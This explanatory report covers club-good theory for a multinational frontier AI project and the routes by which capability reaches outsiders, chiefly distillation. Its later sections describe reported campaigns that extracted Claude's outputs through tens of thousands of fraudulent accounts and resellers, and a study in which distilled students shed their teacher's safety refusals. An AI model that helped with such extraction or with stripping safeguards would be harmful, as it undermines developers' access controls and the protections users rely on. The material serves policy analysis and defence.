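# How Frontier AI Capability Leaks to Outsiders, and What Coalition Membership Is Then Worth

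## Why exclusive access matters to a coalition, and what outsiders could copy

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Private companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build these models now. Several states could instead pool money, staff and computer chips to build one that they could all use. States in such a project are members, and states or developers that it formally excludes are outsiders. Members contribute their share and accept the project's rules in return for capability that outsiders lack. However, outsiders can still obtain some of that capability in several ways, and the more they obtain, the less reason a state has to join.

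Most of the theory about why states join or leave such groups comes from economists who study environmental treaties. These economists start by distinguishing between kinds of goods.

### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Rice is both, which makes it a private good. A streetlight is neither, because people who didn't pay for it can still use it, and their use leaves no less light for others. Economists call such goods public goods, and national defence is the standard example. A film in a cinema is a club good, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

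Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who could pay for a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station never goes on air.

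The line between public and club goods can move. Analogue radio was a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude listeners who do not pay. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and governments prosecute thieves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, excludability depends on technology, law and the cost of keeping people out, as well as on the good itself.

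A joint AI project would probably produce both public goods and club goods. If its safety research lowered the chance of an accident with cross-border effects, every state would benefit, whether or not it had contributed. Use of the model is closer to a club good. Answering one member's question doesn't reduce the model's ability to answer another's, except that each answer briefly occupies some chips, and the project can refuse to serve non-members.

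*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) sets out four conditions for a successful club. There must be something that members can share; each member must benefit, even after paying dues; members must be able to exclude or penalise non-members at fairly low cost; and no member must want to leave. An AI project could plausibly meet the first condition. It is much more doubtful that members could exclude outsiders at low cost, and their wish to stay depends on that.

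### The standard game and its limit of three

Economists call a coalition internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining, and stable if both are true. These definitions go back to work on price cartels in the early 1980s. They assume that only one country joins or leaves at a time, and that it expects the others to keep their membership unchanged but knows they may change their level of effort.

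The simplest version of the game has n identical countries, each of which chooses a contribution q to a public good. In a climate treaty the contribution is a cut in emissions, and in an AI project it might be spending on safety research that anyone can read. Each unit of the total contribution Q is worth b to every country. Contributing q costs a country c·q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country's payoff is therefore bQ − c·q²/2.

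A country outside the coalition counts only its own benefit. One more unit of contribution brings it b and costs it c·q, so it contributes q = b/c. The members of a coalition of k countries act together and count the benefit to all k, so each contributes k times as much, or kb/c.

Now suppose one member leaves. Its own contribution drops from kb/c to b/c. The k − 1 members that remain have one country fewer to care about, and each cuts back by b/c. The total falls by 2(k − 1)b/c, and the lost benefit costs the leaver 2(k − 1), measured in units of b²/c. In the same units, the leaver saves (k² − 1)/2 on its own contribution. The gain from staying in is the difference:

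2(k − 1) − (k² − 1)/2 = −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

The loss from leaving grows in proportion to the size of the coalition, while the saving grows with its square, so the saving soon exceeds the loss. The payoffs below are for ten countries, with b and c both set to 1.

| Coalition size (k) | Payoff of a member | Its payoff if it leaves | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
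| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | −31.5 |

Members do better in a large coalition than in a small one, but a country does better still by leaving a large coalition, so no coalition of more than three countries is stable. In a coalition of three, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) solves a general form of this game and assumes that an indifferent country joins. Nordhaus assumes in a similar climate model that an indifferent country stays out. Ten identical countries then form five coalitions of two, and the average carbon price reaches a fifth of the efficient level.

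A coalition of three countries out of ten achieves little. In the example, full cooperation would raise the combined payoff of all ten by 405, and the coalition of three raises it by 48, about 12 percent of that. With twenty countries, the share is 3 percent. The stable coalition has three members however many countries there are, and the gains it misses grow as the number of countries rises.

Several economists reached similar results in the early 1990s with different models. Hoel, in *International Environment Conventions*, let countries differ in how much they cared about pollution. In Hoel's numerical example, only two countries cooperate, and the outcome hardly differs from no cooperation. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.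 Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models, one of them a repeated game, and concluded from both that treaties without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share the resource. The exact number of signatories varies with the model. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved a closely related model and found two, three or four.

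Kolstad and Toman named this result the paradox of international agreements in a survey of climate policy. They explain that a voluntary agreement is easiest to keep when it achieves little more than no agreement would. Nordhaus calls it the small-coalition paradox, which is more descriptive.

The limit of three rests on assumptions that a real AI project could break, so it should not be read as a forecast. One such assumption is that all countries are alike. Finus and McGinty show that when benefits are very uneven and members can compensate one another, even a coalition of every country can be stable. In one of their examples, two countries receive 65 and 30 percent of the worldwide benefit. States differ enormously in their capacity to build and use frontier AI, so this exception may well be relevant.

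Another assumption is that countries negotiate only once. In *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019), if a country backs out, the rest sign nothing and try again in the next period. Backing out therefore causes a delay, whereas in the standard game it would let the country free-ride on a slightly smaller treaty. Large coalitions then hold if the countries are patient. In *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022), all countries eventually join, but the model assumes that members can never leave, which is a strong condition to put on sovereign states. If a state can leave and the others carry on without it, the incentive to free-ride remains.

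### How an exclusive benefit enlarges the coalition

In the game so far, outsiders enjoy everything the coalition produces. Suppose that each member also receives a membership premium, a benefit that outsiders do not get. To hold a coalition of k countries together, the premium must at least cover what a member would gain by leaving. In the units used above, that gain is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is 1.5 for a coalition of four, 4 for five and 31.5 for all ten. A modest premium adds a member or two, but keeping all ten takes a large one because a country gains most by leaving when all the others contribute.

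Environmental economists looked for such premiums in other negotiations. *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997), a review of the field, discusses tying a climate treaty to cooperation on technology, so that a country that refuses to cut emissions also loses access to the shared research. Tying the two together enlarges the coalition when little of the new technology spills over to non-members. Premiums can also be non-technical. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* (Sacco and Zaccour, 2019) gives the example of Russia, which signed the Kyoto Protocol to improve its standing before a vote on its admission to the World Trade Organization.

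Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, place the exclusivity of an agreement's benefits on a scale from 0, where outsiders benefit as well, to 1, where only members do. Above a certain threshold, every country wants to sign the technology agreement, provided that signing leaves it better off than no agreement would. Below that threshold, only some countries want to sign. For research cooperation, they say exclusivity depends on whether members can patent an innovation, how broadly and for how long. Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, regards some diffusion to non-members as inevitable and still finds that an agreement among all countries can be stable, but only if climate damage is severe enough to justify developing the new technology and spillovers are not very large.

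These theoretical results come from work on clean energy, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject. Any benefit outsiders get without joining reduces the premium for membership. A project that could keep ten members with a perfectly exclusive model might keep far fewer if the model's capabilities leak.

Two complications apply to AI. First, Carraro and Siniscalco point out that exclusive technology gives its holders a competitive advantage, which fades as more countries share it, so members may prefer to keep the coalition small even when others are eager to join. A state that values frontier AI mainly as a lead over its rivals would lose part of that lead with each admission. Second, tying access to obligations can deter countries. Carraro and Marchiori note that linking two issues may bring more countries into the public-good agreement while reducing the number that cooperate on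 technology. Some states would want access to a model but refuse the obligations that come with it.

The main alternative to a premium is a penalty. Nordhaus proposes a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the climate club and calculates that a fairly low rate would get many of them to join, as long as the agreed carbon price is no higher than about $50 per ton. But Kolstad and Toman observe that trade sanctions also hurt the country imposing them, which makes the threat less believable, and Okada adds that each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Withholding a model avoids most of these problems because the project only has to refuse service, though it must also keep the model and the knowledge behind it from getting out by other routes.

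### What can be copied and what cannot

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model and modify it. Developers train the weights, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text; in fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen examples; in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and learns from the scores. All of this takes compute, meaning chips and time on them. Most customers never get the weights and instead send requests to the model through a paid interface, called an API. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models, so there is little to exclude outsiders from.

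Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, lists what a frontier developer has to protect as its models and the three inputs that go into them: algorithms, data and hardware (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The models' behaviour belongs on the list too, because anyone with an account can observe it through the API.

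| Asset | Form it takes | What an outsider with a copy still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file, probably several terabytes for a leading model | Chips to run it |
| Algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods) | Documents, messages, what researchers remember | Chips, data and staff able to apply them |
| Training data | Text in the trillions of words, written examples, ratings of answers | Chips and a training method |
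| Behaviour seen through an API | Answers to requests | A model of its own to train on them |
| Chips | Physical objects | No copy is possible; each chip has to be made |

Weights are the most valuable single item to steal. A thief who has them doesn't need the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. So there is broad agreement, Toner reports, that developers should protect weights first. But stolen weights give the thief only one model as of one date, without the knowledge needed to build the next.

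Methods do help with the next model, and they are much harder to keep secret. An algorithmic secret may be only a sentence or two that a researcher can take to another employer or country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea of a steam engine as a public good and any particular steam engine as a private one. Once the idea is known, nobody can make it secret again, and one more person using it leaves no less for everyone else.

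Chips, like steam engines, are physical goods, so someone who steals one chip has only one chip. Chip designs are information and can leak like any other file, but Toner considers them of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates the overwhelming majority of those. Every other asset in the table also needs chips to be useful. A state that obtained the weights but had few chips could run the model for only a small number of users, while members with large data centres could run it for millions. Members could therefore keep some of the premium even if all the files leaked.

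Capability can reach outsiders in four ways. In distillation, an outsider trains its own model, the student, on answers collected from the project's model, the teacher. This requires only ordinary customer access. In weight theft, an intruder or insider copies the file containing the model's weights, which gives the outsider the finished model. Spies, hackers and departing staff can also bring out methods and training data, which help an outsider build its own models. Finally, an outsider's researchers may find the same ideas independently, and better security at the project would not slow them. Toner warned the senators against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft alone, because Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative themselves.

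## How a model learns from another model's outputs

Distillation started as a way to transfer the abilities of a large model to a small one, not as a way to copy rivals. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed it because large models are expensive to run for many users. The method uses information that an API customer normally doesn't get, so outsiders rely on substitutes. How much capability leaks through an API depends on how good those substitutes are.

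### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose that a teacher has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and that only three words are possible.

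| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Banana | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

Canberra comes first at both temperatures, but at T = 1 the difference in probability between the two wrong answers almost disappears. That difference is worth learning, because a student model that rates Sydney above banana has learned more about Australia than the answer to one question. Hinton and colleagues give the similar example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model is far more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

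The student reads the same sentence and produces its own probabilities q_i, and training adjusts its weights to bring q closer to p. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. A student with scores of 8 for Canberra, 0 for Sydney and 4 for banana gives Canberra 98.2 percent, as the teacher does, so training on the correct answer alone would treat the two models as equally good. But at T = 4, the divergence between them is 0.155. Training pushes each score in proportion to p_i − q_i, so it raises the student's score for Sydney and lowers its score for banana.

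The full loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, usually has two parts. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, it is

L = α·T²·KL(p‖q) + (1 − α)·CE

The first part compares the student and teacher at temperature T. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the correct answer at T = 1, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Corrections from the first part shrink as 1/T², so multiplying it by T² keeps a higher temperature from also weakening the teacher's influence. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the first part.

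"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of this method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

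### What an outsider can do with text alone

Most frontier APIs return text without scores, so the customer in the example receives only the word "Canberra". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the teacher's probabilities then become 100 percent for the word in the answer and zero for everything else, which makes the loss the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. A customer could estimate the original probabilities by repeating the question and counting the replies, but "banana" would appear about once in 3,000 attempts, and a long answer contains thousands of such choices. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation. The original method still works with an open-weight teacher, because whoever runs a model can read its scores.

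The simplest substitute is to fine-tune on the teacher's answers. The outsider sends the teacher many prompts, saves the replies and trains the student to predict them token by token. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the standard baseline for teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude. The method is stable, but Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

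A student can also learn from the teacher's reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and those steps can go into the training data too, although frontier developers often hide them or show customers only a summary. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained students on such summaries from commercial frontier models. The students still gained a meaningful amount of ability, even when the training did not favor the most useful examples.

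A model working as an agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. A record of the whole task shows the student which action the teacher took in each situation. But the record covers only situations the teacher encountered, and the student may end up in quite different ones. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) addresses this by having the teacher rewrite the student's responses, which keeps the training examples close to what the student would have done.

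The teacher can also grade the student's work. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the teacher compares several of its own solutions with the student's attempts and writes a list of weighted criteria. It then checks each attempt against the list, and the student's reward is the weighted share of criteria the attempt meets. In one example, a number-theory problem has no solution because a certain expression is always odd. An attempt that factorised the expression correctly but didn't prove the general point earned 17 of 22 points, while one that invented a derivation and guessed a number earned 5. A judge that gave a single overall score rated the two attempts 0.70 and 0.55, and that narrower gap gives the student a much weaker signal to learn from.

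Hong and colleagues used an open-weight teacher in one comparison so that they could test probability-matching on the same problems. Before training, the student averaged 15.6 percent on four maths competitions and the teacher averaged 56.5. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised the student's average to 17.3 percent, matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts raised it to 32.8, and grading raised it to 45.9. Grading therefore closed 74 percent of the gap between student and teacher without using any probabilities. The problems had definite answers, which make criteria easy to write, but the result suggests that hiding a model's probabilities protects it less than the formula implies.

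A more elaborate method replaces the teacher's missing probabilities with the student's own. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a student with 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) ask a stronger model questions while working on long tasks, and kept the records of tasks that succeeded with this help. The student later tried the same tasks alone. For each token it wrote, the training program computed the student's probability of writing that token with and without the successful record in view, and reinforced the tokens that the record made more likely. The student's average score without help rose from 45.3 to 59.8, compared with 80.7 for the teacher. The best of five other text-only methods reached 51.2.

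### The DeepSeek-R1 students and the compute they saved

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the best-known results on text-only distillation in January 2025. It generated 800,000 examples with R1, its new open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, and fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on them without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

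| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion (37 billion active per token) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
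| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME and nearly as high on MATH. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the student that imitated R1. Imitation was cheaper and worked better for a developer with a decent base model and access to a good teacher.

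In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analyst at that research institute tries to put a figure on the saving. The analyst compares the distilled Qwen models with what it would have taken to reach the same scores through more pretraining. On GPQA the students needed several times less compute, and on MATH they needed orders of magnitude less. (Epoch AI describes these students as learning from R1's probabilities. DeepSeek's own account is that they learned from text R1 had written, which makes the results more relevant to an outsider with an API account.)

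Savings on one benchmark can overstate the general benefit, so Epoch AI also looks at broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a six-fold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold. It doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leading developers' compute, although savings on a narrow set of skills can be much larger.

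Learning from another model's outputs takes little data. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 examples total around 4 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion.

Epoch AI attaches four caveats to the estimate. Small student models lose ability, and its analyst would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Distillation alone probably can't produce models that reason well across many kinds of task, because that takes large-scale reinforcement learning. Leading developers could also reserve their best models for themselves or chosen customers. A shared project could go further and close its API to outsiders altogether. If it did sell them access, a several-fold saving from distillation would cancel much of its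 advantage in chips, at least for the models outsiders could query.

### Why an earlier study found mostly imitation of style

Less than two years before R1, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about copying a model through an API. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The results looked good at first, and human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

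The students did less well on tests with right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a factual test, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained student 81 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Raters without expert knowledge often missed the factual errors in the confident prose.

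The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In a second experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the same 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31. Narrow imitation therefore worked in 2023 too, and the R1 students also scored best in a fairly narrow field, mathematics.

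The training data had also changed. The 2023 students saw at most 150 million tokens of everyday conversation, while the R1 students saw more than twenty times as many tokens, including long worked solutions. The reasoning in those solutions seems to have mattered a lot. In the table, GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model that answered directly, solved fewer than a tenth of the AIME problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter student solved more than a quarter after imitating R1.

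Base models had also improved by 2025. Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model helped much more than additional imitation data, and concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. On that view, the Qwen models had already learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, and R1's examples taught them to apply it. No experiment has separated the effects of the base model, the amount of data and the reasoning, but on any of the three explanations, an outsider without a strong base model of its own gets much less out of a frontier teacher.

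### What transfers poorly

Broad scientific knowledge is hard to fit into a small student, apparently harder than a method of solving problems. From the largest Qwen student to the smallest, the MATH score falls by about 10 points and the GPQA score by 28. The smallest scores 33.8 percent on GPQA, not far above the 25 percent it would get by guessing on the four-option questions, yet it beats GPT-4o on both maths tests.

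A stronger teacher isn't necessarily better for such a student. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) compares teachers of five sizes, from 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. Distillation helped throughout, but beyond a certain point the students gained less from stronger teachers than from weaker ones. These models are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear where that point lies for a frontier teacher. An outsider with enough chips can also avoid much of the problem by training a larger student.

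Long tasks bring a different difficulty, because mistakes compound. A student that copies expert records learns what to do in the situations an expert reaches. A mistake puts it in a situation the records rarely cover, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) applies a standard result about this problem to language models. If the chance of an error at each step is ε and the task has H steps, the total loss can grow in proportion to εH², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss. When a teacher corrects the student's first wrong step and the student continues from there, the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to H.

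*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) compared two ways of training a student model on a teacher's outputs. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra written guidance about the tasks. One group of students learned from the teacher's own records, and the other learned from the teacher's actions at points the student had reached by itself. Over 80 percent of the points the student had reached contained an earlier uncorrected mistake, compared with 14 to 19 percent in the teacher's records, so the second group saw many more corrections. When the students started tasks from the beginning, the two groups did about equally well, with the second slightly ahead. When they started in the middle of tasks that had already gone wrong, the second group recovered clearly more often.

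Longer records also help, probably because they show the teacher noticing and fixing a failure. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the success rate on five command-line tasks rose from 50 to 80 percent when the training records were four times as long, though each task had only eight trials. Agent skills are still hard to copy into small models. The student that Luo and colleagues trained with a teacher available during training improved from 27.3 to 36.7 percent on coding tasks, while the teacher scored 78.1 percent. Corrections also require access to the teacher while the student trains, so an outsider that has only collected old answers can't get them.

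A model can lose safety behaviour when it is trained on another model's outputs. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a student model only on harmless answers from a medical model. The student gave unsafe replies to 86 percent of the test prompts, compared with 66 percent for the teacher and 46 percent for the student's base model before this training. Because the teacher itself failed on two-thirds of the prompts, the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a safer teacher.

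Gudibande and colleagues had found the opposite. Their student models became less toxic when trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because they also learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a student learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals. An outsider that collects only useful answers could therefore gain much of a project's capability but few of its safeguards, even if the project's members had agreed on strict ones.

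### Reinforcement learning and whether a student can pass its teacher

Reinforcement learning is the part of training where a teacher's outputs help least. The clearest illustration is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained on the way to R1. It had been through pretraining but had seen no chosen examples of reasoning. For each question it wrote 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers and the format. The program then rated each attempt against the others:

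A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then gets a rating of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

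The student model has to generate the attempts itself because the method works by comparing what that model does. A teacher's solution shows one good approach, but not which of the student's habits lead to wrong answers. Generating the attempts also uses most of the compute, according to Interconnects, and an outsider can't reduce that compute by buying another model's output. A teacher can still grade the attempts, as in the work of Hong and colleagues.

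R1's training costs were modest. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites about $294,000 in compute for R1's reinforcement learning and $5.6 million for training the underlying model, not counting earlier research and failed experiments.

Distillation can prepare a weak model for reinforcement learning. If all 16 of a model's attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward, so every rating is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek's early trials of reinforcement learning on smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no real improvement on AIME. Imitating a teacher first gives a weak student some successes to build on. DeepSeek trained its six students only by imitation, but its researchers expected that adding reinforcement learning could improve them substantially.

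R1-Zero is imperfect evidence that a developer can do without other companies' models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it added none on purpose. To check whether such material explained the result, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without examples from a reasoning model, although the score is far below the 55.5 percent that a Qwen model of the same size reached by imitating R1.

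A student trained only to imitate its teacher has little chance of surpassing it, because the loss is lowest when the two are identical. Gudibande and colleagues therefore describe the teacher's ability as a rough upper limit. An outsider can raise that limit somewhat by training the student only on the teacher's correct answers. R1 solves 79.8 percent of AIME problems on a single attempt, but for 90.0 percent of them at least one of 64 attempts is correct, so the correct attempts are better training material than R1's typical output. Reinforcement learning can then take the student further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have given them.

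Interconnects describes a case in which a student model may have surpassed its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and the article attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. This suggests that a student can overtake its teacher, but Anthropic had full access to both models, so it does not show that an API customer could do the same. Epoch AI expects distillation mainly to help developers catch up, which would make it easier for them to overtake with their own ideas. DeepSeek's researchers reached a similar view from their own experiments. They call distillation economical and effective, but think that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need large numbers of chips.

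## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 and how much they contributed

American companies and officials accuse at least six Chinese developers of collecting answers from American models to train their own. Chinese researchers describe the practice in their papers, so the dispute is about its scale and how much it helped. Almost every figure comes from the accusers, because the company that runs a model can best see who is using it.

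### What the American developers disclosed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's answer.

MiniMax had more than 13 million of these exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had more than 3.4 million. It wanted similar skills, along with data analysis and image understanding, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, in which it asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

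Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and hid who sent them. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that other firms saw the same actors on their own systems. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

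Anthropic's later figures are larger. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators in a letter of 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, nearly seven times February's figure.

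OpenAI and Google have given fewer numbers. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees, in a 12 February memo to a House committee, of disguising their location to collect ChatGPT's answers. On the same day, Google said private-sector companies had run campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models. In September, OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had also tried to extract its models' reasoning.

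Nobody outside these companies has verified the counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, treats them as allegations and lower bounds in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). The counts leave out whatever Anthropic missed and most use of other companies' models. But they could include exchanges that had nothing to do with training. Anthropic says one reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and a Chinese developer's staff might use Claude just to write software.

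Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports US export controls on chips. It argues that people who do not know about the campaigns wrongly take China's fast progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic's interest is a reason for caution about its view of how much of that progress distillation explains, but not in itself a reason to doubt its counts.

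### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange can be a one-line reply or a long programming session, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much text they contain. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, February's figures for Moonshot and MiniMax together come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks a dataset ten times that size would be very reasonable.

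The table applies the same assumption to each of Anthropic's figures.

| Company and date of disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 1.7–4.3 |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130–325 | 6.5–16 |
| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | 288–720 | 14–36 |
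| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 230–575 | 12–29 |

If Moonshot's September figure includes the exchanges from February, the four companies had about 65 million exchanges, or 0.65 to 1.6 trillion tokens. This is a lot of text for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. Even the higher figure for Alibaba is about 5 percent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model.

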